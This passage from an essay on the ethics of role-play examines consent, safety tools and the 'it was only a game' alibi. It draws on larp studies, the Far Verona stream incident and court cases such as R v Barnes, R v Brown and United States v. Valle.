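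Montola, Stenros and Annika Waern devoted a chapter of their 2009 book on pervasive games to ethics, and looked back on it in a roundtable, *Pervasive Games Ten Years Later*. Stenros thought that they had been too excited about transgressive play and had been "trying to find a way to transgress ethically". He and Waern agreed that they had paid too little attention to privilege, and he said that the player they had imagined was mostly middle-class. Privilege probably matters for markers too, because onlookers may be quicker to give some people the benefit of the doubt than others when they behave strangely in the street. Still, all three stood by much of the chapter, and Montola didn't think it contained anything they shouldn't have said. Stenros also praised a larp that people had played "under the radar" inside the European Parliament building, so he had evidently not given up on unannounced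 play.

### When only the recording travels

During *Prosopopeia*, a player emailed a friend that he had ended up in a foreign city after a confusing series of events and was planning to go home. The player later thought his friend had probably found this somewhat disquieting. The friend had no costume or tone of voice to show him that it was play. Montola and Jonsson give this as an example of how neither players nor organisers can control the border between such a game and ordinary life.

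In this case the markers were missing from the start. More often, they are present during the game but missing from a record that someone shares later. Suppose a courtier films the feast, and a week later Anna's sister sees twenty seconds of it. The clip shows the goblets, but not the briefing, Ben's cheerful behaviour on Friday or the benches on Sunday. If the courtier filmed only the players' faces, it doesn't show the gowns either. Deterding uses the term "collapsed contexts" for situations that bring together audiences with different expectations, and one of his examples is a Facebook feed. Anna's fellow larpers, her mother and her employer may all see the clip there, and she can't explain it to each of them first.

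Chat logs are even easier to strip of their markers. If Carla and Dev play their dungeon game by text, the game's title, the character sheets and three months of earlier messages make it obvious that Carla's dwarf is threatening to cut the throat of Dev's thief. A screenshot of that one message under Carla's name makes the threat seem to be hers, even if nobody has altered the words. Someone can also add a caption giving a false context. Bateson remarked that people too often react to newspaper headlines as though they were in direct contact with the events, forgetting that somebody wrote the headline for their own reasons.

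Carla can reply with the rest of the log. This is more convincing than saying it was a game, since anyone can say that afterwards, but three months of dated messages are hard to invent. However, people have to be willing to read them. Many who saw the screenshot may never see her reply, and those who do will already have formed an impression of her.

### A stranger on the terrace

Suppose the feast has moved to the terrace, beside a public footpath. The woman on her walk sees Ben kneeling and shouts at them to leave him alone. A courtier calls for the guards to remove this peasant. Players can use a line like that to fit a remark about a dishwasher into the game, because everyone at the table knows what the speaker is doing, but the woman hears a man threaten to have her thrown out. Someone needs to stop playing, walk over and tell her in an ordinary voice that this is a larp. Ideally Ben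 would tell her, since he is the one she is worried about.

If the organiser had put up a sign by the path, the woman would have known that the scene was play, but she might still have thought that people who spend their weekends acting out a duchess shaming a knight must enjoy cruelty. The sign also wouldn't have made her a player. She could have refused an order from Anna to kneel without breaking any rule, and Anna couldn't have used the sign as a defence for grabbing her arm.

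Even people who know it is a game may be frightened. Bateson describes a man in a cinema who is terrified when a spear seems to fly at him out of a 3D screen. A walker who has read the sign may be just as frightened when a masked knight runs at her out of the dark. She can avoid the game if she reads the sign at a fork in the path, but not if the path is her only way home.

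## What co-players consent to

The walker on the footpath never joined the game, so nobody can claim she agreed to it. Ben did join, but he may not have agreed to everything that happened in it. Suppose he was invited to a weekend of secret letters, intrigue and dancing, and nobody told him that characters might humiliate one another. When Anna's duchess orders Ben's knight to serve the wine on his knees, Ben knows the order is part of the game, but he may still wonder why Anna thought she could do this to him.

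Anna would have an answer if Ben had agreed to this kind of scene. To agree, he would have needed to know roughly what might happen to his character, but not the plot. *Beyond Consent* (Spencer, 2025) uses the game scholar Evan Torner's distinction between two kinds of transparency. Players have transparency of expectations if they know what may and may not come up in a game, and transparency of information if little about the game is kept secret from them. The organiser could have told Ben that nobles may shame their servants in public without revealing that the duchess had heard about the battle. In Spencer's example, a player asks the group before the game whether they would accept his character betraying theirs, but doesn't say when or why it will happen.

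Ben must also have been free to refuse. If Anna decides whom to invite to next year's game, he may agree to things he would rather not do. Bowman and Hugaas, in *Philosophies of Psychological Safety in Analog Role-playing Game Discourses*, point out that some people have learned to say yes when they mean no, and that players with more status may find it easier to speak up because more people support them. Spencer borrows a related argument from Robin West, who writes about sex and the law. West thinks that sex can harm people even when they consent to it, if they consent because they depend on someone for money or because their culture expects it of them.

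Any agreement also covers some things and not others. In *Fat Man Down*, a scenario Montola describes, the group must cast its fattest man as someone whose weight is destroying his life, and the others' improvised lines become attacks on the player himself. A man who knowingly takes that part has agreed to hear insults about his own body. Ben might accept insults to the knight's courage without accepting any about his own stammer.

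Ben can also change his mind. Susan Haarman argues in her editorial for the *Special Issue on Consent in Analog Role-Playing Games* that a person may consent one minute and no longer consent the next. If Ben agreed to the scene on Friday and finds on Saturday that he can't bear it, he needs a way out that he knows about and the others will respect.

The conclusions Ben can draw about Anna depend on what she knew. Suppose the organiser told her that every player had received a list of possible scenes, including public humiliation, but had forgotten to send it to Ben. Anna had good reason to think he had agreed, so his complaint is mainly with the organiser. If Anna knew he had never received the list, his complaint is with her, because she went ahead without finding out whether he would mind.

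### Two harrowing games

Montola's interview study allows a rough comparison between players who knew what was coming and players who didn't. He interviewed ten people about a scenario called *Gang Rape* and five about one called *The Journey*. Both games were designed to make players feel horror, disgust and powerlessness. Nearly all fifteen valued the experience, though they didn't consider it fun.

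Wrigstad wrote the game *Gang Rape* in 2008, partly to comment on how hard it is to convict people of the crime in Sweden. It lasts about two hours, and the players describe the assault in words without touching one another. The attackers' players decide what physically happens, while the victim's player decides what the attackers feel. The game has no game master and no secrets, and its rules require everyone to read the whole booklet before they begin.

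*The Journey* follows four survivors through a ruined world for about three hours. Each player gets instructions one scene at a time, for 26 scenes in all. The instructions fix what happens, and the players work out how and why. Players therefore discover how bleak and intense the game is only as they play. One character, the Man, is powerless to protect the woman he travels with, and his player can't change that.

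None of the ten *Gang Rape* players regretted playing it or thought it unethical, and some considered it valuable and important. Nobody quit after starting. Two were disappointed that it was less intense than they had expected.

*The Journey* had admirers too, including a player who praised its mature and respectful tone. One man who had played the Man thought the game was brilliant, but said he "could have done without it". He wasn't sure he wanted to run it for friends and make them feel so bad. Another player of the same character cried a lot, took frequent short breaks to ease his breathing, and still hated the game when Montola interviewed him. A third, whom Montola did not interview, left early in a session, and the game master took over his part.

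Montola concludes that the rules of *Gang Rape* help people make as informed a decision as possible, and that the ethics of *The Journey* are more complicated. The *Gang Rape* players may have been so content partly because the booklet had put others off. Wrigstad told Montola about a group of women who asked him to run the game, then spent two hours convincing themselves that it wasn't a good night for it. They looked to him to push them, but he refused because he thought it unethical. They spent the rest of the evening talking about rape and about pressure in their own lives, and he considered it probably the most successful run of the game. In most studies, it would be a flaw if people likely to have a bad time dropped out beforehand, but here it suggests that disclosure worked, because it gave people a chance to refuse.

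However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of the character. All three players who had trouble with *The Journey* played the Man, and Montola suspects that players come to loathe his inaction and find it hard to understand. Someone who had read every scene in advance might have hated playing him just as much.

The sample is also small and unusual. The interviewees were very experienced, often with ten to twenty years of role-playing, and Montola found them through Nordic role-playing conventions, where people go looking for such games. For *Gang Rape* he interviewed every player he could reach, but players with bad memories may be harder to reach. One person refused to talk to him about *Fat Man Down* because of a bad experience with it. Bowman and Hugaas describe the same problem in whole communities, where the people who stay tell the group's story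 and those who left because they felt unsafe are rarely heard. Montola says he can't judge from so few people whether the games are psychologically safe.

Being glad afterwards doesn't show that someone consented, either. Montola compares his players with the participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving other people painful electric shocks. In a follow-up, 84 per cent said they were glad or very glad to have taken part. But Milgram had deceived them about the experiment, so they were glad about something they had never agreed to. The *Gang Rape* players' decision to go ahead after reading the booklet is better evidence that they consented.

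### Why players carried on

Some of Montola's interviewees wanted to be elsewhere while they were playing, but stayed because they felt a duty to give one another the powerful experience they had all come for. The player who hated *The Journey* considered walking out, and thought he might have stayed out of respect for the others, who were playing very well. Others believed stopping halfway would feel worse than finishing, because they would miss the relief of getting through it. One player said leaving would have made him face his conflicting feelings sooner and more strongly. A *Gang Rape* player recalled that at some point he stopped thinking about what was happening and concentrated on reaching the end.

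Montola concludes that these pressures make safe words unreliable. To use one, a player has to notice that he wants to stop, decide that it is acceptable to spoil the scene for everyone else, and say the word. Bowman and Hugaas add that someone deeply immersed in playing a hardened, immortal vampire may stop checking on his own limits, which are lower than the vampire's. So the fact that nobody quit *Gang Rape* is weak evidence that everyone was willing at every moment.

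Co-players can also notice reluctance and push on in good faith. Montola interviewed two *Gang Rape* players together, one who had played the victim and one who had played an attacker. The victim's player had seen the other struggling and had used the power to dictate his feelings to prolong the scene, because it didn't seem horrible enough yet. "I hope that was okay for you," the victim's player said. The other answered that he had sincerely hated the situation, but not because of his co-player, who only learned in the interview how he had felt. They had both signed up for something unpleasant, so his discomfort could have meant that the game was working or that he needed it to stop.

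Ben's conduct at the feast is just as hard to interpret. If he serves the wine without complaint, he may be enjoying the knight's disgrace or waiting for it to end.

### What signing up covers

Role-players disagree about how much a player accepts by signing up. Some of it is plainly implied. Torner says that when someone runs the horror game *Call of Cthulhu* for him, he knows from the genre that his character will very likely die. If it does, he has little reason to complain that nobody asked him. Organisers can make expectations clearer by publishing a list of "ingredients". Bowman and Hugaas describe a larp that lists yelling. A player who is triggered when someone yells at her may be too overwhelmed to go on, but it doesn't follow that the person who yelled has harmed her.

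Signing up for a game is weaker evidence of consent when the cue about its content is weak, as "royal court" is. Of the 303 Reddit stories about "nightmare" game masters in Femia's *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs*, 76 explicitly described poorly communicated expectations. In 133, the game master was a stranger or a casual acquaintance. Some players were so desperate for a game that they joined the first one they found. In 24 stories, players worried that raising a problem would ruin the game, whether or not they raised it. These complaints can't show how common such problems are, but they do show that people join and stay in games for reasons other than liking what happens in them.

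Asking people outright doesn't always solve the problem. In a hypothetical example from Femia, a game master who loves horror films asks a player what she wants to avoid. The thought of blood makes her ill, so she says gore. Later he describes an arrow going through her character's arm and blood trickling down the sleeve. She feels betrayed because she told him her limit, but he thinks he respected it. Femia recommends that groups discuss concrete examples and play a trial session before they commit to a long campaign. A trial would be especially useful for new players, who may not yet know what they want to refuse.

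Michał Mochocki, a historian of larp discourse whose work Bowman and Hugaas discuss, sees a shift in who has to speak up. Around 2010, Nordic and American writers on larp relied on safe words and expected the person on the receiving end to state her limits. By about 2014 they encouraged players to check on each other, and from 2016 they made whoever starts a scene responsible for getting agreement first. Bowman and Hugaas, who took part in these debates, think the history was messier. They also reject his claim that the later writers wanted to avoid all risks, and say the aim was to reduce harm and get more out of consensual play.

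Critics of explicit consent can point out that people don't always know in advance what they will value. One co-writer of Haarman's editorial would normally never have consented to harsh rejection or heartbreak in a game, but found it cathartic when it came up in a larp. Bowman and Hugaas also mention players who prefer not to be asked before others act, even if that is riskier. If Anna had to clear every insult with Ben, the scene would suffer for both of them.

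But Ben can agree beforehand not to be asked. The organiser might write that nobles may humiliate servants without warning, that nobody will interrupt the game to negotiate, and that anyone can leave a scene at any time. A player who signs up after reading that has explicitly accepted surprises of that kind. Bowman and Hugaas similarly advise groups to spell out which safety practices they will and won't follow. The larper who enjoyed her heartbreak shows that surprises can be worth having, but her experience doesn't entitle Anna to decide for Ben that he would enjoy one.

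Spencer points out that a player may have a trauma she doesn't know about until the game touches on it, so even a perfect briefing couldn't have prepared her. If the group looks only at consent, it may decide that everyone followed the rules and that she should have managed her own feelings. Spencer wants to keep informed consent but treat it as part of care ethics, an approach that puts relationships and particular circumstances before abstract rules. He uses Maurice Hamington's version, in which people should find out what someone needs without assuming they already know, extend their empathy beyond those closest to them, and adapt what they do to each person. A game master might ask open questions instead of relying on a checklist, talk to players privately, and get in touch between sessions.

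This asks a lot of people who have met to play a game. Spencer also recommends friendships outside the game, though he admits this can be more of an aspiration than a practical plan. But his argument helps with a case where consent alone is a poor guide. Suppose Ben had read the full list and happily agreed to the feast, but the laughter brought back something from his schooldays that he had forgotten. Anna couldn't have known this would happen, so nobody has reason to think badly of her for the scene up to then. If she sees that he has gone pale and still orders him to pour another glass, the fact that he signed the list does little to excuse her.

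### Checking in and opting out

Role-players have developed techniques for finding out how someone is during play, and Koljonen has written about two that need no words. In the OK Check-In, Anna makes the OK sign at Ben with her thumb and forefinger. He answers with a thumbs-up if he is fine. If he turns his thumb down or holds his hand flat, she helps him out of the scene. In the Lookdown, Ben shields his eyes with a hand and walks away. Nobody asks him why, and he doesn't have to stop the scene for the others.

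The check-in takes some of the burden off Ben, because Anna has to ask. His thumbs-up would be better evidence than his silence, though a newcomer might give it automatically with the whole table watching. Bowman and Hugaas report that some players feel safe once a group introduces such a technique, even if nobody uses it, while others need to see someone use it and the group respect it. If Anna has never seen anyone do a Lookdown at these weekends, she shouldn't take that as a sign that everyone is happy.

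At a table, players may use the X-Card, which John Stavropoulos developed in 2013. An uncomfortable player points to a card with an X on it, and the group changes the subject without asking why. In Ron Edwards's lines and veils, players name before play the content to keep out altogether (lines) and the content that may happen as long as nobody describes it (veils). But Haarman's editorial mentions a player who found both techniques triggering and avoided tables that used them. This led in part to the Luxton Technique, in which the group openly discusses traumatic material when it comes up. One objection to the X-Card was that "no questions asked" resembled the way abusers silence people. A rule that lets Ben leave without explaining himself could make another player feel that nobody wants to hear what is wrong.

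### The last episode of *Far Verona*

On 24 March 2020, the cyberpunk campaign *Far Verona* streamed what turned out to be its last episode. Adam Koebel, a well-known game designer, had been its game master since 2018. In *It's All Fun and Games 'Til Somebody Loses an I*, Klein and Voorhees (2024) transcribed part of the recording, including pauses and gestures, to see how the players handled the final scene. They call the main player in it EE. Her character, Johnny, was a robot who needed repairs, and Koebel played Rocket, a mechanic who offered to do them in a back room.

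Another player's character, Haley, was worried about Johnny going off alone. Koebel began to describe Rocket's expression on hearing that she might come too, then broke off and asked EE to roll dice to see how much Johnny noticed. Johnny noticed nothing, so EE had him tell Haley that he knew Rocket and could trust him. The players jokingly agreed that Johnny would call "help" if he was in danger.

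In the back room, Rocket began to flirt. Johnny answered his compliments cheerfully and turned the conversation back to the repairs. EE pushed her chair back from her computer as she described Johnny stepping away. Koebel had Rocket tremble and scold himself. EE then said in her own voice that she didn't think anyone had programmed Johnny to recognise or respond to attraction. Koebel replied that Johnny hadn't been programmed to drive a car either. Speaking as Johnny again, EE told Rocket that he wasn't "thirsty", slang for sexually interested, but was open to new adventures. When Rocket said he was starting the repair, Johnny said "okay, sure", and EE added that Johnny had no idea what Rocket was going to do. Koebel narrated Rocket using a device on Johnny and the sexual response it produced, then laughed and ended the episode.

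A week later, Koebel announced a break, which became permanent. He said he usually discussed themes, lines and veils, and safety before a campaign, and apologised for not having done so this time. In a later blog post, he pointed out that such streams are unrehearsed and that he had been improvising in public. EE said that the scene had felt premeditated. She had recently told him that she wanted Johnny to be able to say no to more people. She also objected that he had ended the episode too abruptly for the players to respond within the game.

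Everyone involved knew they were playing a game, and the stream made that clear to the audience. Koebel could also attribute the act to a character. None of this gave EE a say in what Rocket did to Johnny. Johnny's "okay, sure" didn't either, since EE had just made clear that Johnny was agreeing to a repair without knowing what it involved.

Klein and Voorhees call the scene a sexual assault on both Johnny and EE. They argue that EE refused several times and that safety tools wrongly rely on direct refusals. They cite research by Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith, who found that people ordinarily refuse indirectly, and that young men who seemed unable to understand such refusals in sexual situations clearly understood them in others. Koebel had Rocket react to Johnny's step away as a rejection, so Klein and Voorhees conclude that Koebel recognised the refusal and carried on. In their view,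 EE didn't simply stop the game because an audience of thousands put pressure on her to stay in character and because Koebel, as game master, had much more control over the scene. The agreed "help" was useless to her because it was a signal between two characters. If Johnny had called it out, Haley might have come running, but nobody would have known that EE wanted to stop.

The recording shows what Koebel responded to, but not what he thought. He might have taken every refusal as Johnny's alone, and in many stories one character's reluctance is an obstacle for another. Two players laughed when Johnny patted Rocket's hand, which may have made the players seem more comfortable than they were. But a game master who can't tell whether reluctance belongs to the character or the player has a reason to stop and ask. Koebel had even more reason because the group had never discussed sexual content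 and EE had stepped out of character to explain why it didn't suit Johnny.

Klein and Voorhees doubt that a standard safety tool would have saved the scene. Their argument is convincing for the X-Card, since EE would have had to interrupt a live show to use it. It is less convincing for lines and veils, because players can settle those in private before the show. Koebel was probably right that the missing conversation mattered, since EE could have used it to rule out all sexual scenes or accept only some. But even without that conversation, he had her repeated attempts to steer the scene elsewhere to guide him.

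## What may follow from play in ordinary life

Ben may have agreed to everything that happened at the feast and still face consequences for it on Monday. On one old view of play, this shouldn't happen. The philosopher Kurt Riezler, in a 1941 essay that Stenros quotes, described play as an area that people agree to isolate from ordinary life. Things in it mean what the players decide they mean, and no chain of cause and effect is supposed to connect it with the world outside. For example, a chess player who loses her queen loses nothing outside the game.

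Riezler added a qualification: "If there still are such chains they are disregarded." Players can't really cut the chains, which would mean that nothing followed from the game. They can only disregard them, by agreeing not to let what follows count. When the knight kneels on a stone floor for an hour, Ben's knees hurt whatever anyone has agreed. The players can agree only that his sore knees are no sign of ill will.

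The anthropologist Thomas Malaby, who had done fieldwork among backgammon gamblers in Greece, objects in his 2006 draft *Stopping Play* to treating games as inherently "separable, safe, and pleasurable". Stenros reports that Malaby concluded any game can have material, social and cultural consequences, including games without a stake, where players risk their status and relationships instead of money. Poremba mentions that mountain climbing is a form of play that can be quite dangerous. She also points out that people can approach the stock market in a playful spirit, or regard their jobs as set apart from who they are. Play can therefore have real consequences, and an activity isn't necessarily play just because it feels separate.

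The two positions are closer than they first appear. Malaby accepts that games are "relatively separate" from everyday life, to a degree that varies between cultures, and he wants scholars to study how people maintain and violate the boundary. Riezler makes the separation depend on an agreement. Even the French theorist Roger Caillois, perhaps the strictest defender of the boundary, claimed only that play should be separate from the rest of life, as Stenros points out. If the separation is a rule that players try to keep, they can keep it even when the game has many consequences in ordinary life, and it then matters what those consequences are and whom they affect.

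### What people stake

If a woman wins £200 from a friend at poker, nobody calls her a thief, because he knew when he bought his chips that he might lose them. If she also takes his coat and says it was part of the game, she has no alibi, because he never staked the coat. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference, since the coat may be worth much less than £200.

Some players hope for lasting effects. Therapists and teachers run larps because they want participants to gain something they can use afterward, such as the confidence to apply for a job. An alibi can therefore hold even when play has consequences, but only if those consequences stay within what the participants accepted and don't affect people who never joined.

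The second limit is harder to apply, because losses can affect people who aren't playing. If Ben twists his ankle while dancing at court, a colleague has to cover his shift on Monday, but it would be silly to think worse of Anna for asking him to dance. Now suppose the poker player knows that her friend is betting his rent money and has two children at home, and she takes the bet. The children weren't playing, and she could see that the loss would hurt them. People can reasonably draw conclusions about her from that, even though her friend consented and she kept to the rules. The limit seems to concern serious losses that a player could foresee and avoid, though people may disagree about which losses are serious.

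An alibi also doesn't settle who pays for damage. If Anna, playing the duchess, throws wine over a doublet Ben has borrowed, the other players may be sure that she isn't spiteful and still expect her to pay the cleaner.

### Ben loses his job

Suppose one of the courtiers is Helen, who manages the office where Ben is on a trial period. She laughs with the others when the knight kneels. A week later, she has to decide whether to keep Ben on, and she can't stop picturing him on the floor with the wine jug. She concludes that nobody would respect him and lets him go.

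Ben had read the list of possible scenes and agreed to see his knight humiliated, but he had not agreed to put his job at risk. He knelt because the knight would, and Helen concluded that Ben himself is submissive. The alibi is supposed to prevent this kind of inference from character to player, and in this case Ben is the one who needed the alibi. Helen may not have noticed that she was making the inference, and she can't simply forget what she saw. But she could have asked a colleague who wasn't at the feast to judge his work.

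Ben knew his manager would be there, but he didn't thereby accept the risk of being judged for his knight's behaviour. He would have accepted that risk if he had joined a public contest, where everyone expects to be judged. He joined the larp on the understanding that the others would not hold the knight's behaviour against him, and someone who relies on a promise hasn't agreed to accept the consequences if the other person breaks it.

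Again, whether people should think worse of Anna depends on what she knew. If she knew that Helen was about to decide on his job, she was at least careless. If she had no idea that Helen was his manager, she did nothing that reflects badly on her, though she may feel terrible and offer to help him find work.

Helen had joined the game and broke its terms, but the loss can also occur when nobody breaks them. Suppose the duchess commands the knight to renounce his other lord, and Anna picks up Ben's phone and texts his real employer that he is leaving at once. Everyone at the table knows it is a scene, and Ben may be laughing too hard to stop her. His employer reads a resignation and offers the job to someone else. Anna can't blame the outcome on the employer's failure to play along. She sent a real message to someone who didn't know there was a game. He had never promised to disregard anything,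 and he acted reasonably in taking the message as a resignation.

### Feelings that remain

Players who promise not to fire one another over a game still can't promise to feel nothing, because bleed is involuntary. Hugaas proposes that bleed has a perception threshold, so a game may affect a player before she notices. Ben might honestly tell everyone on Sunday that he is fine and realise on Wednesday that he has been avoiding Anna's calls.

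Larpers often expect some bleed and set aside time to deal with it in a debriefing, a structured conversation right after the game. Players may first take off a piece of costume or say goodbye to their characters, to mark that they are speaking as themselves again, and then take turns saying how they are while the others listen without arguing. An organiser may ask them to refer to the characters by name, so that Ben says "when the duchess called the knight a coward" instead of "when you called me a coward". Anyone who played a harsh scene with someone can look for that person afterwards, and the organiser may name somebody players can ring during the week, since some feelings only come up later.

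Besides offering comfort, the debriefing lets Ben ask Anna whether any of the scene was about him. At the feast, he could see only the duchess. Now Anna can tell him that she made up the battle on the spot, and he can watch how she reacts to the question. If a real quarrel got into the scene, they may discover it before each goes home with untested assumptions about the other.

A debriefing can't change the fact that Ben didn't agree, though, or get his job back. It's also a weak test of whether everyone is well, since by Sunday afternoon people are tired and want to catch their trains.

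Suppose that Ben goes to the debriefing and believes everything Anna tells him, but still hears the duchess whenever she laughs. He stops going to her parties, and by autumn they are no longer friends. This is a loss to both of them, perhaps a bigger one than the job. Yet Ben still accepts Anna's alibi. If he had left because he decided that she enjoyed hurting him, the friendship would have ended for a reason the alibi was meant to exclude.

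It is unclear whether they had accepted this loss. People who sign up for an intense larp know it may leave them with feelings, but few would say they had agreed to risk a friendship. What Anna does next may matter more than what they both signed. If she gives him time, she is treating his reaction as an effect of the game. But if she keeps telling him to get over it because it was only a game, she is using the alibi to dismiss a harm that has nothing to do with her motives, and he may start to think worse of her for that.

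### When a tackle becomes a crime

Courts sometimes have to decide whether a person can excuse harm by saying it was part of a game. They rule only on legal liability, and whether that person's friends should trust him again may have a different answer. But the rulings are useful here because judges must explain which facts matter.

An amateur footballer, Barnes, seriously injured an opponent's leg with a sliding tackle. He accepted that the tackle was hard but maintained that it was fair. A jury convicted him of inflicting grievous bodily harm, but the English Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2004. *R v Barnes*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 5RB, presents the issue as the threshold for bringing criminal proceedings over an incident in a sporting event.

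*Regina v Barnes*, a digest of the case, quotes Lord Woolf's explanation that a victim's consent is always a defence if there is no bodily harm but is generally irrelevant if there is, "exceptional situations apart". Contact sport is one of the exceptions. A footballer accepts some risk of injury by playing, and the court had to decide how much.

The Court of Appeal asked whether the conduct went beyond what a player could reasonably be regarded as having accepted by taking part, not just whether it broke the rules of football. Players know that fouls are common, so a late tackle can earn a red card and still be something the injured man accepted. Relevant facts included the kind of sport, the level of play, the force, the risk of injury and the defendant's state of mind. A jury might consider whether the tackle was so late or so violent that nobody could put it down to instinct or misjudgement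 in the heat of the game. The conviction couldn't stand because the trial judge hadn't explained clearly enough how to tell which acts players consent to, but the court did not rule that the tackle was acceptable.

The judges also thought that prosecutors should reserve the criminal law for sufficiently grave conduct, because most organised sports have their own disciplinary procedures. Edge Hill University's *criminal law sport* counts only a handful of prosecutions in English professional football, including those for Lee Bowyer's fight with a teammate and Eric Cantona's attack on a spectator. Neither incident had much to do with winning the ball, but players can also be prosecuted for what they do while trying to win it. A court later jailed a footballer named Chapman, who had pleaded guilty over an injury he caused with a tackle.

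Much of this carries over to the feast. Ben didn't agree to each insult, and a duchess who is slightly crueller than the briefing suggested may have committed something like a foul. The organiser can have a word with Anna without anyone concluding that she is vicious. If she slaps him hard enough to loosen a tooth, she can't excuse it by saying that duchesses did such things, because the players came for a scene about humiliation, not a fight. But larps lack the long common experience that lets almost any adult in England say what a normal football tackle looks like. A group that invents its game on Friday has much less to go on when it asks on Sunday what a player could reasonably have expected.

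### Consent that a court will not honour

In Barnes, the two sides could argue about how much the injured player had accepted. In *R v Brown* (1993), all the men involved had consented. They had injured one another in private during sadomasochistic sex, and nobody had complained. The House of Lords, then the highest court for England, upheld their convictions by three votes to two. The majority held that consent was no defence to injuries of that degree unless there was a good reason in the public interest to allow it, and that sexual pleasure was not such a reason. The dissenting judges thought that the criminal law should not interfere with what these men did in private.

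Both the men in Brown and footballers may know exactly what they are doing, so mutual understanding doesn't explain the difference between the cases. *A Different Ball Game*, an article on consent in contact sport, calls Brown the leading case and says its policy considerations have greatly shaped the debate about sporting injuries. The article argues that liability in sport really depends on the nature of the defendant's act. If so, talk of the players' consent may sometimes express a judgment about the activity itself. English judges have long had such concerns. In a Victorian case about prize fighting, several mentioned the danger of a breach of the peace, which would affect people outside the fight.

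Suppose Ben asks for the knight's punishment to be real, and Anna whips him until he bleeds. He is delighted, and the other players, who all knew and agreed, accept her alibi and think no worse of her. She might still have no defence in court, because the group's permission doesn't bind the law, and a judge could well decide that a larp is more like the sadomasochism in Brown than like football. But a conviction wouldn't prove that Anna had been cruel to Ben.

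### Fantasy or conspiracy

*United States v. Gilberto Valle* (Second Circuit, 2015) concerned a New York police officer who spent his nights on a fetish website, exchanging graphic messages about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. He also sent his correspondents photographs of the women. Nobody suffered a physical injury, but his wife found the messages after putting spyware on their shared laptop, moved out with their baby daughter and contacted the federal authorities. A jury convicted Valle of conspiring to kidnap, but the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the appeals court agreed with the judge by two votes to one.

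Conspiracy takes at least two people who really agree to commit a crime and intend to carry it out. Under the Second Circuit's rule, if one of them is only pretending, the other isn't conspiring with anyone, whatever he believes. So a shared fiction here would have meant that there was no conspiracy to excuse.

In *United States v. Valle* (2014), the trial judge noted that the site described itself as a fantasy sexual fetish website. The appeals court didn't rely on this seemingly obvious defence. A label on the front page covers every conversation on the site, including any between people who mean what they write. The FBI's lead agent looked for disclaimers in the messages themselves. He and his colleagues classed 21 of Valle's 24 correspondents as engaged in fantasy, and he testified that those people had used the word. The other three had shared what looked like real details and said they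 were serious. The court rejected this distinction because many of the "fantasy" chats didn't contain a disclaimer either.

It also compared the content of the two groups of chats. In both, Valle sent women's Facebook photographs, haggled over his kidnapping fee, described watching his victims and talked about using chloroform. He settled on a date, a price of $4,000 and a place of delivery with one man who the government accepted was fantasising. One evening he talked to a supposed conspirator about kidnapping a woman, and an hour later he talked to a supposed fantasist about kidnapping the same woman. The prosecution had to persuade the jury that he was serious only in the first conversation.

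The allegedly serious plans were also impossible to carry out together. On 20 February 2012, Valle was supposed to lure his wife to India or Pakistan, abduct a second woman in Manhattan and abduct a third from her home in Ohio. He had no human-sized oven or cabin in the woods, and had made no effort to get either. He didn't know his correspondents' real names, and none of them ever tried to speak by phone. When a date for a kidnapping passed, they moved on to another woman.

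The prosecution's best evidence concerned what Valle did away from the chats. He had looked up how to kidnap someone and how to make chloroform. He sent a man in England, whom he knew as Moody Blues, a "blueprint" for abducting a college friend in Maryland, and he had lunch with her that same month. The court answered that he had brought his wife and baby to the lunch, that he regularly met her when he was in the area, and that he had acquired none of the materials the blueprint listed. He had also given a false surname for her and claimed not to know her exact address. After he told Moody Blues about the lunch, the two men didn't speak for a month.

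Judge Chester Straub, dissenting, thought the majority had taken over the jury's job. To convict, the jurors needed to find only one real agreement about one woman and some act to further it. Moody Blues had asked whether Valle would really go through with it. Valle said yes and later called the kidnapping an "absolute truth". Straub thought Valle could have hidden his friend's address because he didn't trust his accomplice. The missed date didn't change Straub's view either, because conspirators are guilty even if they later drop the plan. He also accused the majority of circular reasoning. It had dismissed the internet searches because they took place in a context of fantasy, when the jury might have used those searches to decide whether it was fantasy.

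The charge of circularity has some force, since what someone looks up in private is good evidence of whether he is only playing, as he insists. But the majority had other grounds for thinking it was fantasy, such as the three abductions on one day. Straub's strongest quotations are also weaker than they look. Two men acting out a story about kidnappers would have their characters promise each other that they were serious, so the promise fits a fantasy as well as a plot. The word "fantasy" is no more reliable, since real plotters could use it as cover. Evidence from outside the messages therefore matters a great deal, and the lunch in Maryland is the hardest part of it to dismiss. The prosecution also helped the majority's case by conceding that 21 very similar sets of chats were harmless.

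The court held that no reasonable jury could be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Valle wasn't role-playing, which is weaker than finding that he was. Where the evidence supports guilt and innocence about equally, a criminal court must acquit. Valle's wife had no such duty when deciding whether to go on living with him, and she left before any trial. The judges wrote that fantasies of violence against women do harm by contributing to a culture of exploitation, but that not every harm is a matter for federal criminal law.

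Even if Valle and all 24 correspondents understood one another perfectly, the women in the photographs had not agreed to take part. Strangers discussed their bodies and, in some cases, details of their lives, and several of the women had to testify about it in public. The correspondents might accept the fiction as an explanation for what Valle wrote, but the women have much less reason to overlook that he used them for it.

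He had also looked up one woman in a restricted police database, after discussing with a correspondent how to kidnap her. The appeals court reversed his conviction for that too, because the computer-crime statute was ambiguous and judges must read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But nobody disputed that he had made the search or that it broke the police department's rules, so his colleagues could hold it against him without deciding whether the chats were a fantasy.

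## How groups judge the excuse "it is what my character would do"

Most disputes about role-play come up during a game and never reach a court. A player does something that annoys the others and says it is what his character would do.

The blogger behind Indie Game Reading Club defended two similar characters this way. The first was a thief in *Dungeons & Dragons* who withheld good treasure from the group and abandoned companions in trouble, which the other players resented. The second was the Delinquent, a ready-made character type in *Masks*, a game about teenage superheroes. She was just as selfish and immature, but the group mostly supported her behavior.

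The blogger had permission to play the Delinquent in *Masks* but had to beg forgiveness for the thief, and attributes the difference to what each game rewards, why the characters stay together, and the genre. The rules of *Masks* encourage the Delinquent's player to break rules and resist adults, and the game is about teenagers struggling to grow up, so a teammate who lets the others down is part of what everyone wants from the game. In many traditional fantasy games, the characters travel together only because they are more effective as a team, and a thief who robs the team undermines that reason.

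Other players may still object to behavior that a rulebook permits. While the *Masks* group was collecting points for a battle, the blogger announced that the Delinquent wasn't there to support the team. This was in character, but it annoyed a player who wanted the team to fight as efficiently as possible.

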